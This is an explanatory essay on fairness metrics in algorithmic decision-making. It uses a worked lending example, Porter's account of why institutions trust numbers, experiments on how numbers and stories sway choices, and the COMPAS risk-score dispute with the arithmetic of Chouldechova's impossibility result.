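# Numbers as evidence in algorithmic fairness: when metrics give ethical claims authority and when they displace other evidence

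## What is a fairness metric, and what other evidence of unfairness is there?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that score, sort or recognise people do so fairly. Much of it concerns systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release from jail, and it draws on computer science, law and philosophy. Much of the work is quantification, which means turning a concern into numbers that people can compare and report. This usually produces a fairness metric, a statistic that compares how an algorithm treats different groups or individuals, or the errors it makes about them. But people also learn that a system is unfair by being treated unfairly themselves, and companies and public bodies then have to decide how much weight to give that knowledge.

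Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, describes the only woman of colour on a team working on virtual-reality software. The device gave her white virtual hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that someone with one hand could use. She cited papers on how diversity brings users back, and when that failed, she described her own experience with the headset. She was told that nobody had asked for it, and the product ended up with grey hands.

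In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial software that analyses faces. They broke down its errors by gender and skin type, and found that it did worst on darker-skinned women. The complaint is much the same: this product does not work for people like me. But Widder notes that theirs made it into testimony before the US Congress, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the disparity they measured has since shrunk.

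The comparison is loose, because Buolamwini and Gebru were publishing about other people's products, while the engineer was asking her own team for extra work. That difference alone might explain a lot, though only Buolamwini and Gebru's complaint came with a table.

### One table, three metrics

In this invented example, a lender has a score that forecasts each applicant's chance of default. As a trial, it lends to 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, regardless of their scores, and waits to see who repays.

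| Score (forecast chance of default) | Group A: applicants | Group A: defaulted | Group B: applicants | Group B: defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 30 | 3 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 22 | 100 | 32 |

After the trial, the lender plans to refuse anyone with a score of 50%.

Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate, regardless of which applicants would have repaid. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, write it as P(accepted | group a) = P(accepted | group b). Here 80 of the 100 applicants in group A would get a loan and 60 of the 100 in group B, so the rule misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

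The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the algorithm wrongly flags as having it. Here the predicted outcome is default, so the rate covers only the borrowers who repaid, 78 in group A and 68 in group B. The lender would refuse 10 of the 78 in group A (13%) and 20 of the 68 in group B (29%), so a reliable borrower is more than twice as likely to be refused in group B as in group A.

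Calibration is the condition that a given score means the same probability of the outcome in every group. To check it, read the table row by row. Of the people with a score of 10%, one in ten defaulted in both groups; at 30% it was three in ten, and at 50% it was half. The score is perfectly calibrated. So the lender can truthfully report a flawless result on calibration while a critic, using the same table, truthfully reports a large gap in false positives. (When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, an imperfect score cannot in general equalise both, which is what lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending.)

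The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate with a different denominator, dividing the number of people wrongly flagged by the total number flagged. Statisticians usually call this the false discovery rate. In this table, it is 10 of 20 in group A and 20 of 40 in group B, so both groups have a rate of one half and the disparity disappears.

### What somebody chose beforehand

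The false positive rates depend on the threshold the lender chooses. If it refuses everyone with a score of 30% or more, it accepts 60 people in group A and 30 in group B, and the false positive rates rise to 31% and 60%. The gap between the rates widens from 17 percentage points to 30, but their ratio falls from 2.3 to 2.0, so the lender could truthfully present the stricter rule as an improvement by reporting the ratio. Calibration stays the same because it does not depend on the threshold. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) tried 28 ways of evaluating the same model and found that its score on a fairness metric changed markedly with the choice, which the paper says can be exploited for "fairness hacking".

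Somebody also chose the outcome. Barocas and colleagues point out that "default" has no single definition. In the US Federal Reserve data they analyse, it covers anyone who fell 90 days behind on at least one account, acquired a new collection account, or acquired an adverse public record. In other cases, the outcome is further from what people care about. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses models that US healthcare organisations use to pick patients for extra care. Many of these models use the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Patients with poor access to care cost less for the same illness, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Risk tools in criminal justice have a similar problem because they use arrest as a stand-in for crime.

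Fairness metrics also depend on whose records exist. Real lenders seldom run a trial like the one above. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) explain in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a lender learns about repayment only from people to whom it lent, and a court learns about re-arrest only from people it released. Records can also omit a group altogether. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the hiring service of Barcelona's public employment agency and found no candidates aged 55 or over in its pipeline, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Only a comparison with the population outside the pipeline could reveal this, because shortlisting rates cover only the candidates inside it. Gender was also missing from 24% of the records.

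The choice of groups can also hide a disparity. Galdón-Clavell found no statistically significant difference between the overall rates at which the Barcelona agency shortlisted women and men. In mid-salary jobs it shortlisted women at about 79% of the men's rate, and it shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the men's rate, though that last figure rests on only 285 entries. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on Black women who lost discrimination suits. The women could not show sex discrimination because white women did not suffer it, or race discrimination because Black men did not.

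All this assumes the only options are a loan or no loan. Mitchell and colleagues observe that a lender could also offer longer terms at lower interest, an option that a fairness metric would not reveal.

### Evidence that does not come as a rate

Complaints and testimony report lived experience, meaning what people know about a system because it has affected them. They can establish a harm that nobody thought to record. For example, usage logs don't record that a headset gives a woman someone else's hands. *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination* (Narayanan, 2022) illustrates this with a study of Uber drivers co-written by several Uber employees. The study attributed a 7% gap in hourly earnings between men and women to where people drove, how long they had been on the platform and how fast they drove. It also noted that women were 2.7 times as likely to leave the platform,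 but did not investigate why. The researchers had no data on harassment complaints, but women who had quit could have told them whether harassment was a reason.

A single person usually cannot tell whether her experience is part of a pattern. Narayanan retells the story of a British screenwriter who learned from a researcher that only a fifth of the country's screenwriters were women. She was surprised, because screenwriters never get to meet each other. She could not have learned this rate by reflecting on her own career.

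Case files show why an institution made its decision about one person, and they can weaken a complaint as well as support it. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes an inquiry by New York's financial regulator into a bank's credit decisions. For each person who had complained, the bank could point to factors such as income, debt or missed payments, and the regulator found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. But a good reason in one person's file does not show whether such reasons disadvantage one group more than another, so investigators need rates to determine that.

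Interviews with the people who build and run a system can show how a number was produced, or that none exists. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports that some teams inferred fairness from overall accuracy, which can hide poor results for a subgroup, and that others used no fairness metric. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a developer of a tool for assessing the risk of forced labour at sea worries that "when we see people as data, we're abstracting out lots of things". Interviews are a poor guide to how common a practice or view is. Widder's 75 technologists, for instance, were recruited partly through one another's recommendations, so they may not be representative.

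Professional judgement can expose a bad measurement. Jacobs and Wallach cite Sarah Wysocki, a schoolteacher who got a low score from a statistical model of teaching quality but excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. Professional judgement can also be biased in ways the professional does not notice. One study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry found that judges who were free to depart from an algorithm's bail recommendation were more likely to override it and impose cash bail on Black defendants than on white ones, a pattern that only a comparison across many cases could show.

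Legal argument is another kind of evidence, which establishes who has to explain a disparity and what counts as an explanation. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. According to Narayanan, a plaintiff starts by showing something like a gap in outcomes, which is enough to begin the case but not to decide it. The employer must then show that business necessity justifies its practice. If it does, the plaintiff may still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would achieve the same end. European law leaves even more to the court. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) stresses that judges there interpret the key concepts in context and decide which evidence is relevant.

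### Three questions that run together

Someone may object to a fairness metric because they think the figure is wrong. They may also accept the figure but deny that it measures fairness, or grant that it measures at least part of fairness but deny that it should settle what to do. People often answer one of these objections as if it were another.

Whether a metric is accurate is mostly a statistical matter. In the lending example, group B's false positive rate of 29% comes from 68 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 40%. More data would narrow this range. *Access Denied* (2025) relays advice that auditors publish such ranges instead of the single values they have commonly published.

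More data does not help much in establishing whether a metric measures fairness. That is a question of validity, meaning whether a measure captures what people say it does. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. It satisfies demographic parity, yet it has set up the second group to do badly in the job. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adds that an algorithm can pass group fairness tests while predicting the wrong quantity. Philosophers disagree about how closely even the best metrics are tied to fairness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy account, Brian Hedden holds that a score must be calibrated within groups to be fair, because otherwise the same score is stronger evidence about one person than about another. Deborah Hellman treats a difference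 between groups in the balance of false positives and false negatives as only a sign of possible unfairness. Some complaints do not depend on comparing groups. Someone refused by an inaccurate or inexplicable system may have a grievance even if the system treats everyone equally badly.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness definitions are really about values, and that conducting them in mathematics excludes the people with the most at stake. That seems right about the lending table, since both sides can agree on every number in it and still disagree about whether it matters more that a score means the same thing for everyone or that reliable borrowers face the same risk of refusal.

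Whether a metric should settle a decision is a separate question, because the same number can call for different responses. Wrongly flagging more people in one group is a very different problem when the flag leads to jail than when it leads to an offer of help. A bad product can also score well on a fairness metric. Narayanan describes hiring tools that supposedly predict job performance from a candidate's body language and speech on video, and calls them "elaborate random number generators". Making such a tool select groups at equal rates is fairly easy. An employer could accept that the rates are accurate, and that equal rates are part of fairness, and still have every reason not to buy it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that because satisfying any single metric cannot certify a system as fair, regulators should make organisations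 justify the criterion they chose and identify the fairness concerns it does not address.

### Legitimising and displacing

A number legitimises a concern when an institution believes the concern, or acts on it, because it is now expressed as a number. The concern has gained epistemic authority, the power of a person or a kind of evidence to be believed and acted on. Displacement occurs when measured evidence leads an institution to ignore, discount or never gather other relevant evidence. One metric can both legitimise a concern and displace other evidence, even within the same company.

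These are claims about causes, so they need a comparison. Good evidence of legitimising would be a case where an institution heard a complaint and set it aside, then acted once a figure showed the same problem, with little else changing in between. Usually something else does change, such as a newspaper publishing the figure or someone filing a lawsuit at the same time.

Displacement is harder to show, because an institution that never listened to complaints cannot have stopped listening because of a metric. The virtual-reality team discounted its engineer's word, but nothing in her account suggests that it relied on figures about hands instead. Widder makes the stronger claim that quantified methods such as model cards (short standard documents describing a model's uses, limits and measured performance) risk displacing lived experience to the same degree that they get people to take AI ethics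 seriously. Cases like the engineer's cannot establish this by themselves. Better evidence would be minutes of a meeting in which managers dismissed a complaint because the error rates were within limits, or a complaints line that lost its staff once a dashboard was running. A comparison of similar teams with and without metrics would be better still, because it could show which teams heard more from the people affected.

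Displacement is hardest to show when the other evidence was never gathered. The Barcelona agency kept no record of why its analysts left candidates off a shortlist, but Galdón-Clavell does not indicate that a metric was the reason for the missing records. To call this gap displacement, a researcher would have to find someone who had proposed keeping such records and been told that the numbers were enough.

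## Why do institutions trust numbers?

A manager may rely on a number because it convinces her, or because she expects to have to defend her decision to people who do not trust her. She might even think a fairness metric is poor and still prefer it to her own opinion, because she is harder to accuse of favouritism if she follows a formula. The best-known theory of why institutions quantify is that they need to defend their decisions, but most of the experiments study whether numbers convince people.

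### Numbers as a defence against distrust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that governments and social scientists took up numbers more because of pressure from outsiders than because physicists had done so well with them, which is the familiar explanation. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) gives a shorter version of the argument.

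Members of close-knit groups know and trust one another, so they can rely on judgement, including skills they could not fully put into words. Outsiders cannot check that kind of knowledge, and if they are suspicious and have some power, an expert's judgement starts to look like bias. The expert can answer them by following fixed rules. Calculation suits this well because anyone who follows the same steps should get the same result. Mechanical objectivity is the ideal that following fixed rules, rather than personal judgement, makes a finding trustworthy. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" because it lets strangers accept a result without knowing the person who produced it.

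If this is right, heavy reliance on numbers can be a sign of weak authority. Porter's example is American accountancy. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of its leaders argued that figures alone often mislead, and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's professional judgement. Government regulators wanted standard categories, because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. The accountants largely lost, and had to set up their own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything to them. Accountants still have influence, but Porter thinks it depends on their appearing not to use any discretion. He says much the same of economists who do cost-benefit analysis, who have, in his words, "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence".

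Porter's fullest case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built flood defences and waterways. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, so they seldom looked hard at its arithmetic. A 1936 law then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction. Porter does not think the law changed much by itself, but budgets were growing and so was the opposition. Electricity companies objected to competition from public dams, and railway companies objected to canals. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings to ask how the Corps had estimated future freight or chosen its interest rate. They seldom won, but the Corps now had to spell out its methods.

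A quarrel with the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the western states, made things worse. Both the Corps and the Bureau wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits was to decide which agency got the job. But each agency measured benefits in its own way, and the two methods gave contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. Afterwards, uniform methods seemed to be the only way to avoid another such fight. The Bureau of the Budget promoted them, and academic economists increasingly helped to apply them. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both lost some of their freedom in planning.

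The numbers determined what the agencies argued about in the Kings River dispute, but they did not settle it, and they seem to have convinced few people, if any, in Porter's account. The lender and the critic in the lending example are in a similar position, since each has a defensible metric and no reason to adopt the other's. A regulator could end their argument by imposing one metric on both, but that would not show that the chosen metric was right.

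Porter's theory fits the engineer on the virtual-reality team less well. He would expect judgement to count in a small group of colleagues like hers, but they still did not take her word. Perhaps groups do not trust all their members equally, a point that feminist critics of objectivity take much further. The theory better fits the people she was trying to persuade. A product manager who has to justify extra work to her own superiors can pass on a figure more easily than her confidence in a colleague.

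### What a common scale shows and hides

Before the Corps could compare benefits with costs, it had to express safer towns and cheaper freight in dollars. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), call this commensuration, which means measuring different things on a common scale so that people can rank them or trade them off. Fairness metrics also do this. The lender's false positive rate counts every wrongly refused borrower equally, whether she wanted the money for a holiday or for the car that gets her to work. The rate omits that difference, but comparing it across groups shows that wrongful refusals fall more heavily on group B.

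Commensuration can reveal an injustice that people would otherwise struggle to describe. In 1974 a consultant to Washington State scored a range of government jobs for factors such as skill and responsibility, and added up the points. Jobs held mostly by women paid about 20% less than jobs held mostly by men with the same number of points. Without a common scale, the state could have replied that a secretary's work and an electrician's were too different to compare. The women could use the points as evidence, although the points were themselves open to dispute.

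A common scale can also leave out what people object to losing. Espeland studied the plan for the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded much of the Yavapai people's reservation at Fort McDowell. Planners at the Bureau of Reclamation could put a value on the land and weigh it against the dam's benefits. Many Yavapai thought the planners should not be valuing the land at all, because they did not think of it as something that had a price. A higher valuation would not have met this objection.

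Numbers also lose information as people pass them on. In *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied how international indicators of human rights, violence against women and human trafficking are made. The specialists who build an indicator often know its faults, such as which countries had poor data and where they had to use a proxy. Those qualifications tend to get lost as the figure reaches officials, journalists and campaigners, so the people furthest from the data may have the most confidence in the figure.

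The same thing could easily happen to group B's false positive rate of 29%. The lender's statistician knows how uncertain the figure is with so few borrowers, but her slide for the managers might give only the 29%, and the board might hear only that the system wrongly refuses group B more than twice as often as group A. Merry's point is closely connected to Porter's, because numbers spread easily when strangers can use them without knowing what their makers know, including the reasons for caution.

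### Researchers who admit to using judgement

People who turn fairness into mathematics do not necessarily want judgement kept out of it. The French sociologist Bilel Benbouzid (2022) found this in *L’équité dans la machine*, which traces about a decade of published disputes among researchers who work on fairness in machine learning.

His account begins with the dispute over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica pointed to the tool's unequal error rates, and its maker, Northpointe, answered that the scores met a version of calibration. The proof that a score cannot in general satisfy both criteria showed researchers that they had to choose between them, but it did not establish which one they should choose.

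Other researchers defined fairness for individuals rather than groups. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly, which requires some measure of how similar two people are for a given task. They suggested that a regulator might impose this measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and did not claim that mathematics could supply it. They also suggested that the measure should stay open to public discussion and revision.

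Under a later proposal, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different demographic group. To work that out, the modeller has to draw a diagram of what causes what, which commits her to a theory of how discrimination happens. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object that it may make no sense to imagine changing a person's race while holding the rest of her life fixed, because race partly consists of social relations that are also part of the rest of her life.

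On Benbouzid's reading, each of these moves leaves less to automatic procedure and more to interpretation. He says that his sequence does not follow the order in which the metrics appeared. He contrasts mechanical objectivity with *jugement exercé*, or exercised judgement, an idea he takes from the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison. Experts who exercise judgement in this sense admit that they are interpreting and give their reasons. Benbouzid thinks an ethically acceptable algorithm can only be "reasonably partial". He contrasts this with Porter's history, in which the wish to appear neutral drove the spread of statistics.

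This partly qualifies Porter's theory. Fairness researchers work under considerable public and political scrutiny, which he argues ought to push them towards fixed rules, yet many have gone the other way. People can therefore put an ethical concern into numbers without pretending that the numbers are neutral. But these researchers also meet at the same annual conference and write largely for one another, and Porter expects judgement to survive in that kind of community.

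Benbouzid studied the researchers' published arguments, not the offices where people use their metrics. A choice that researchers openly defend as a judgement can reach a bank's compliance department as a threshold to meet. Dwork's proposal would have this effect almost by design, because the regulator would judge who counts as similar and the lender would then apply a rule.

### Do people give more weight to whatever has a number?

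Some recent experiments suggest that people find numbers persuasive in themselves, at least when choosing between two options. Porter's argument does not require this to be true.

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants and registered their plans in advance. In the basic design, participants chose between two options, each better on one attribute. For instance, one software engineer was more likely to rise through the company and the other was more likely to stay. The researchers randomly chose which attribute to give as a number and showed the other in words, icons, letter grades or bars, trying to keep the information the same. The table shows how often people chose one of the two options in seven of the eight main experiments.

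| Choice, and number of participants | Chosen when its stronger attribute was the number | Chosen when its weaker attribute was the number |
|---|---|---|
| Better-rated but dearer hotel (1,000) | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade (1,000) | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Better-connected conference site (1,000) | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Engineer more likely to advance (about 1,000 of 2,000) | 44.2% | 21.8% |
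| Worker with the better maths score, for real pay (1,000) | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with the better finance score, real donation, in person (701) | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| The same charity, nationally representative US sample (602) | 56.0% | 25.9% |

The differences range from 12 to 30 percentage points. Cohen's h, a standardised difference between two proportions, ranges from 0.25 to 0.62 in the experiments where the researchers report it. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A version run through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram attracted 236 of the intended 1,000 people. It found a similar gap of about 13 points, but with so few participants the result fell just short of statistical significance.

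The promotion experiment is the most useful for thinking about fairness metrics because it included two further groups. When both attributes were numbers, 27.9% chose the engineer more likely to advance. When both were in words, 32.7% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choices shifted when only one attribute had a number. Vague wording cannot explain the shift, since the researchers told participants exactly what the words meant (for example, "almost certain" meant 95%). It appears that quantifying only one side of a trade-off distorts the choice, while quantifying both sides, or neither, does not.

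Whether over-weighting numbers does harm depends on which information is quantified. In the hiring experiment, participants earned five cents for every trivia question their chosen worker answered correctly. Maths scores predicted trivia results better than the other available score, which came from a game about angles. Participants who saw the angles score as a number earned 6% less than those who saw the maths score as a number. Likewise, a manager who over-weights a measure of unfairness may do better than one who weighs everything evenly if the measure is valid, but will do worse if it is bad.

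Chang and colleagues think people favor numbers mainly because they are easy to compare. In their eighth experiment, people chose between two plans for a park, one with greater benefit to the community and one with greater efficiency. With simple scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, 84% chose the more beneficial plan when benefit was given as a number, and 75% did when efficiency was. When other participants saw the same values written as 51/68 and 23/92, the shares were 73% and 78%, so giving a quality as a number no longer increased its influence and may have slightly reduced it. People who said they felt comfortable with numbers were more swayed by them, but measured mathematical skill made no clear difference.

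Nobody in these experiments had to defend a choice to a hostile outsider, so numbers seem to influence choices even without the pressure Porter describes. It is less clear that they displace other evidence. Participants may give extra weight to the quantified attribute, or they may neglect the unquantified one. Either would produce the same shift in choices, and Chang and colleagues leave that question to future research.

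### Stories last longer

People seem to remember stories better than statistics. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, asked people to guess whether a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product was positive. Each participant saw three products. For one, they received a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 sampled reviews were positive. For another, they received a story, which was a single review with several sentences about the reviewer's experience (stale fish, a rude waiter). For the third, they received no information. They guessed immediately and again a day later. The final sample had 985 people.

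At first the statistic moved beliefs slightly more than the story did, by 20.6 percentage points against 18.3. After a day, the statistic's effect had fallen to 5.6 points and the story's to 12.3. When asked what they remembered, 61% of people correctly recalled that they had received a story and whether it was positive or negative, compared with 27% for the statistic. Only 7% could recall the exact figures. The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports that statistics lost 73% of their influence over the day and stories lost 32%.

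The two sets of experiments are compatible, because Chang and colleagues' participants had the numbers in front of them when they chose, while Graeber and colleagues' participants had to remember them. In a policy brief based on this work, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) advise using statistics when people will act soon and stories when they will act later.

This may help explain why numbers have so much influence in institutions, where people don't have to remember them. Managers see the error rates in a monthly report each time they meet. A user's account of what happened to her may not appear in any report, and then it can influence the meeting only if someone there has heard it and decides to bring it up. If that is right, writing testimony down and putting it on the agenda would matter more than making it vivid.

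Stories also keep some influence after people learn that they are irrelevant. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) gave 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on an imaginary company, either alone or with a short supporting story. In some cases, they then told participants that the verdict concerned a different company and was therefore irrelevant. The verdict alone still moved beliefs by about 1 percentage point, and the verdict with a story moved them by 4.2. The effect is small, and what the researchers call a statistic is one analyst's opinion, not a rate. Still, the result gives some support to officials who worry that a memorable complaint will keep influencing people after it has been refuted.

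### Figures that make a biased system look fair

Very few experiments test how figures affect people's trust in an AI system that treats groups differently. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately discriminatory model of who would pass the American bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, which sounds high but is below the 94.8% it would have scored by predicting that everybody would pass.

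The 83 participants each judged eight candidates after seeing the model's predictions. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction. Another also saw figures on the model's accuracy. The last group saw those figures, charts of the candidate's scores, and short profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair.

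People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also trusted it more than the group that saw the least. The group with the least information rated the model's fairness across races at an average of 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while each of the other groups gave it 4.8. Accuracy figures alone did not significantly raise trust, and ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. With 27 or 28 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is probably best read as showing that a lot of correct but irrelevant detail can make a discriminatory system more acceptable, not as an estimate of any single figure's effect.

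Trust can also increase when a system actually improves. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people perceived a fairer algorithm as fairer and therefore trusted its decisions more. This is compatible with Correll and colleagues' result, since people may notice a change in how a system behaves and still be poor at telling relevant figures from irrelevant ones. Neither experiment tested a fairness metric from an outside auditor or a label showing that a system had passed an audit, so they offer only indirect evidence about how a manager or regulator would respond to either.

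### What a laboratory choice leaves out

Experiments like these can isolate the effect of a number by holding much else constant. Chang and colleagues gave people the same information as a number or as a bar, so any difference in their responses had to come from the format. Testimony and error rates seldom contain the same information. When the engineer asked for controls that a person with one hand could use, she told the team something that a percentage score would not have. An institution that ignores her loses that information, and the experiments do not measure that loss.

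Most of the participants were also ordinary members of the public making one quick decision alone. A committee might correct its members' habits, for example if one member's job is to ask what the figures omit. But if comfort with numbers makes people more susceptible, as it did in the charity experiment, a department full of analysts could favor the quantified side more than the public does. We can't tell from either result which happens more often.

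This research leaves Porter's own claim largely untested. A study could test it by telling half the participants that they will have to justify their choice to a suspicious stranger. If Porter is right, those participants should rely on the number more than the others do, even when they privately rate it as a poor measure. That result would be hard to explain by ease of comparison alone.

The laboratory experiments also leave out the politics of deciding what to count, because Chang and colleagues chose at random which attribute got a number. In a company, somebody makes that choice, as managers do when they set performance targets, and that person may prefer a particular outcome. In the promotion experiment, moving the number from one attribute to the other raised the share of people who chose the engineer more likely to advance from 22% to 44%. Someone who controlled which attribute got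 the number could have changed who was promoted without falsifying anything.

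## When has a number made a complaint of unfairness hard to ignore?

The best-known statistic about an unfair algorithm is probably the one the American news organisation ProPublica published about COMPAS in May 2016. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who stayed free of new arrests for two years, the tool had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. Other people had published similar statistics before and attracted much less notice, so this obvious example may be weaker evidence than it seems that a number can make institutions face a complaint they have been ignoring.

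### What ProPublica counted

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters explain that they made a public records request for the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They chose Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. They kept the people scored before trial, looked up their later arrests, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. A score of 5 or more, which the vendor Northpointe labels medium or high risk, counted as a flag. Their main table covers 7,214 people, including these two groups:

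| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but flagged | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but not flagged | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Flagged, and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

So the tool's mistakes tended to make Black defendants look more dangerous than they were and white defendants less so.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters' data included too many reoffenders. They had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up unless those people had been arrested again. This error raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but it made little difference to the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

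As US Attorney General, Eric Holder had already warned that risk scores might worsen unjust disparities, and had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them for bias. The commission had no such study under way when ProPublica asked about it.

In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army's correctional services had already published a study of 532 men in a work-release programme, using scores from a different risk tool. The tool wrongly classified 42.7% of the African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men and 25% of the Hispanic men. ProPublica borrowed its method from this study. Whiteacre's sample was much smaller and the gap he found was somewhat smaller, but those differences hardly seem enough to explain why only ProPublica's study became famous.

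ProPublica also had a large audience and knew how to tell a story. *Machine Bias*, the article that presented the findings, opened with two people. One was an 18-year-old Black woman who had picked up a child's bicycle. COMPAS rated her high risk. The other was a 41-year-old white man who had been caught shoplifting and had armed robberies on his record. COMPAS rated him low risk. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for another theft.

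Narayanan believes the investigation had its impact because it put a number to the experience of discrimination, although he has since come to think that quantitative methods more often miss discrimination than reveal it. Whiteacre's study suggests that a number alone was not enough. The two stories alone would probably not have been enough either, because Northpointe could have called them a coincidence or found two cases that pointed the other way. It could not dismiss 805 people that way, and it answered with its own statistics.

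### How both sides could be right

Northpointe replied that a flag meant much the same thing for both groups. The last row of the table supports this, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel analysed the same data and also found no evidence of predictive bias by race.

In its answer to the company, ProPublica pointed out that Northpointe was describing the tool from the point of view of its customers, who are mainly judges. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged person is to reoffend. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to flag her anyway. These are different questions, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the answers are connected:

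FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR is the false positive rate, as before.

Northpointe's test was that PPV should be the same in both groups, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. (It resembles calibration but applies to everyone above a threshold at once, and a calibrated score can fail it.)

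The equation is easier to follow with counts of people. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two invented groups. Each group contains 300 people who will reoffend, but the first group has 600 people and the second has 1,000, so the base rates are 50% and 30%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 210 | 210 |
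| Everyone flagged (210 ÷ 0.6) | 350 | 350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 140 | 140 |
| Will not reoffend | 300 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 140 ÷ 300 = 46.7% | 140 ÷ 700 = 20% |

The tool makes the same number of mistakes in both groups, but those mistakes affect 300 people in the first group and 700 in the second.

The algebra follows the same steps. The reoffenders the tool flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, it also flags (1 − PPV) / PPV people who will not reoffend, or two for every three in this example. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group that will not reoffend, gives the false positive rate. So if two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, and no such tool exists.

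In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so any tool that passed Northpointe's test would have produced some imbalance. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted when she raised the threshold from 4 to 7, a change some critics had wanted.

But the equation would also hold with a smaller gap than the one ProPublica found. COMPAS missed 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones. If it had missed 28% in both groups, with the PPVs unchanged, the white false positive rate would have been about 32% instead of 23%. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders and flagged a smaller share of white people overall. Closing the gap by lowering the Black false positive rate to 23%, with the PPV still at 63%, would have meant missing about 62% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

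The base rates are also an imperfect measure of reoffending because they count arrests. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. That would undermine Northpointe's defence as well, since its PPV is based on the same arrests.

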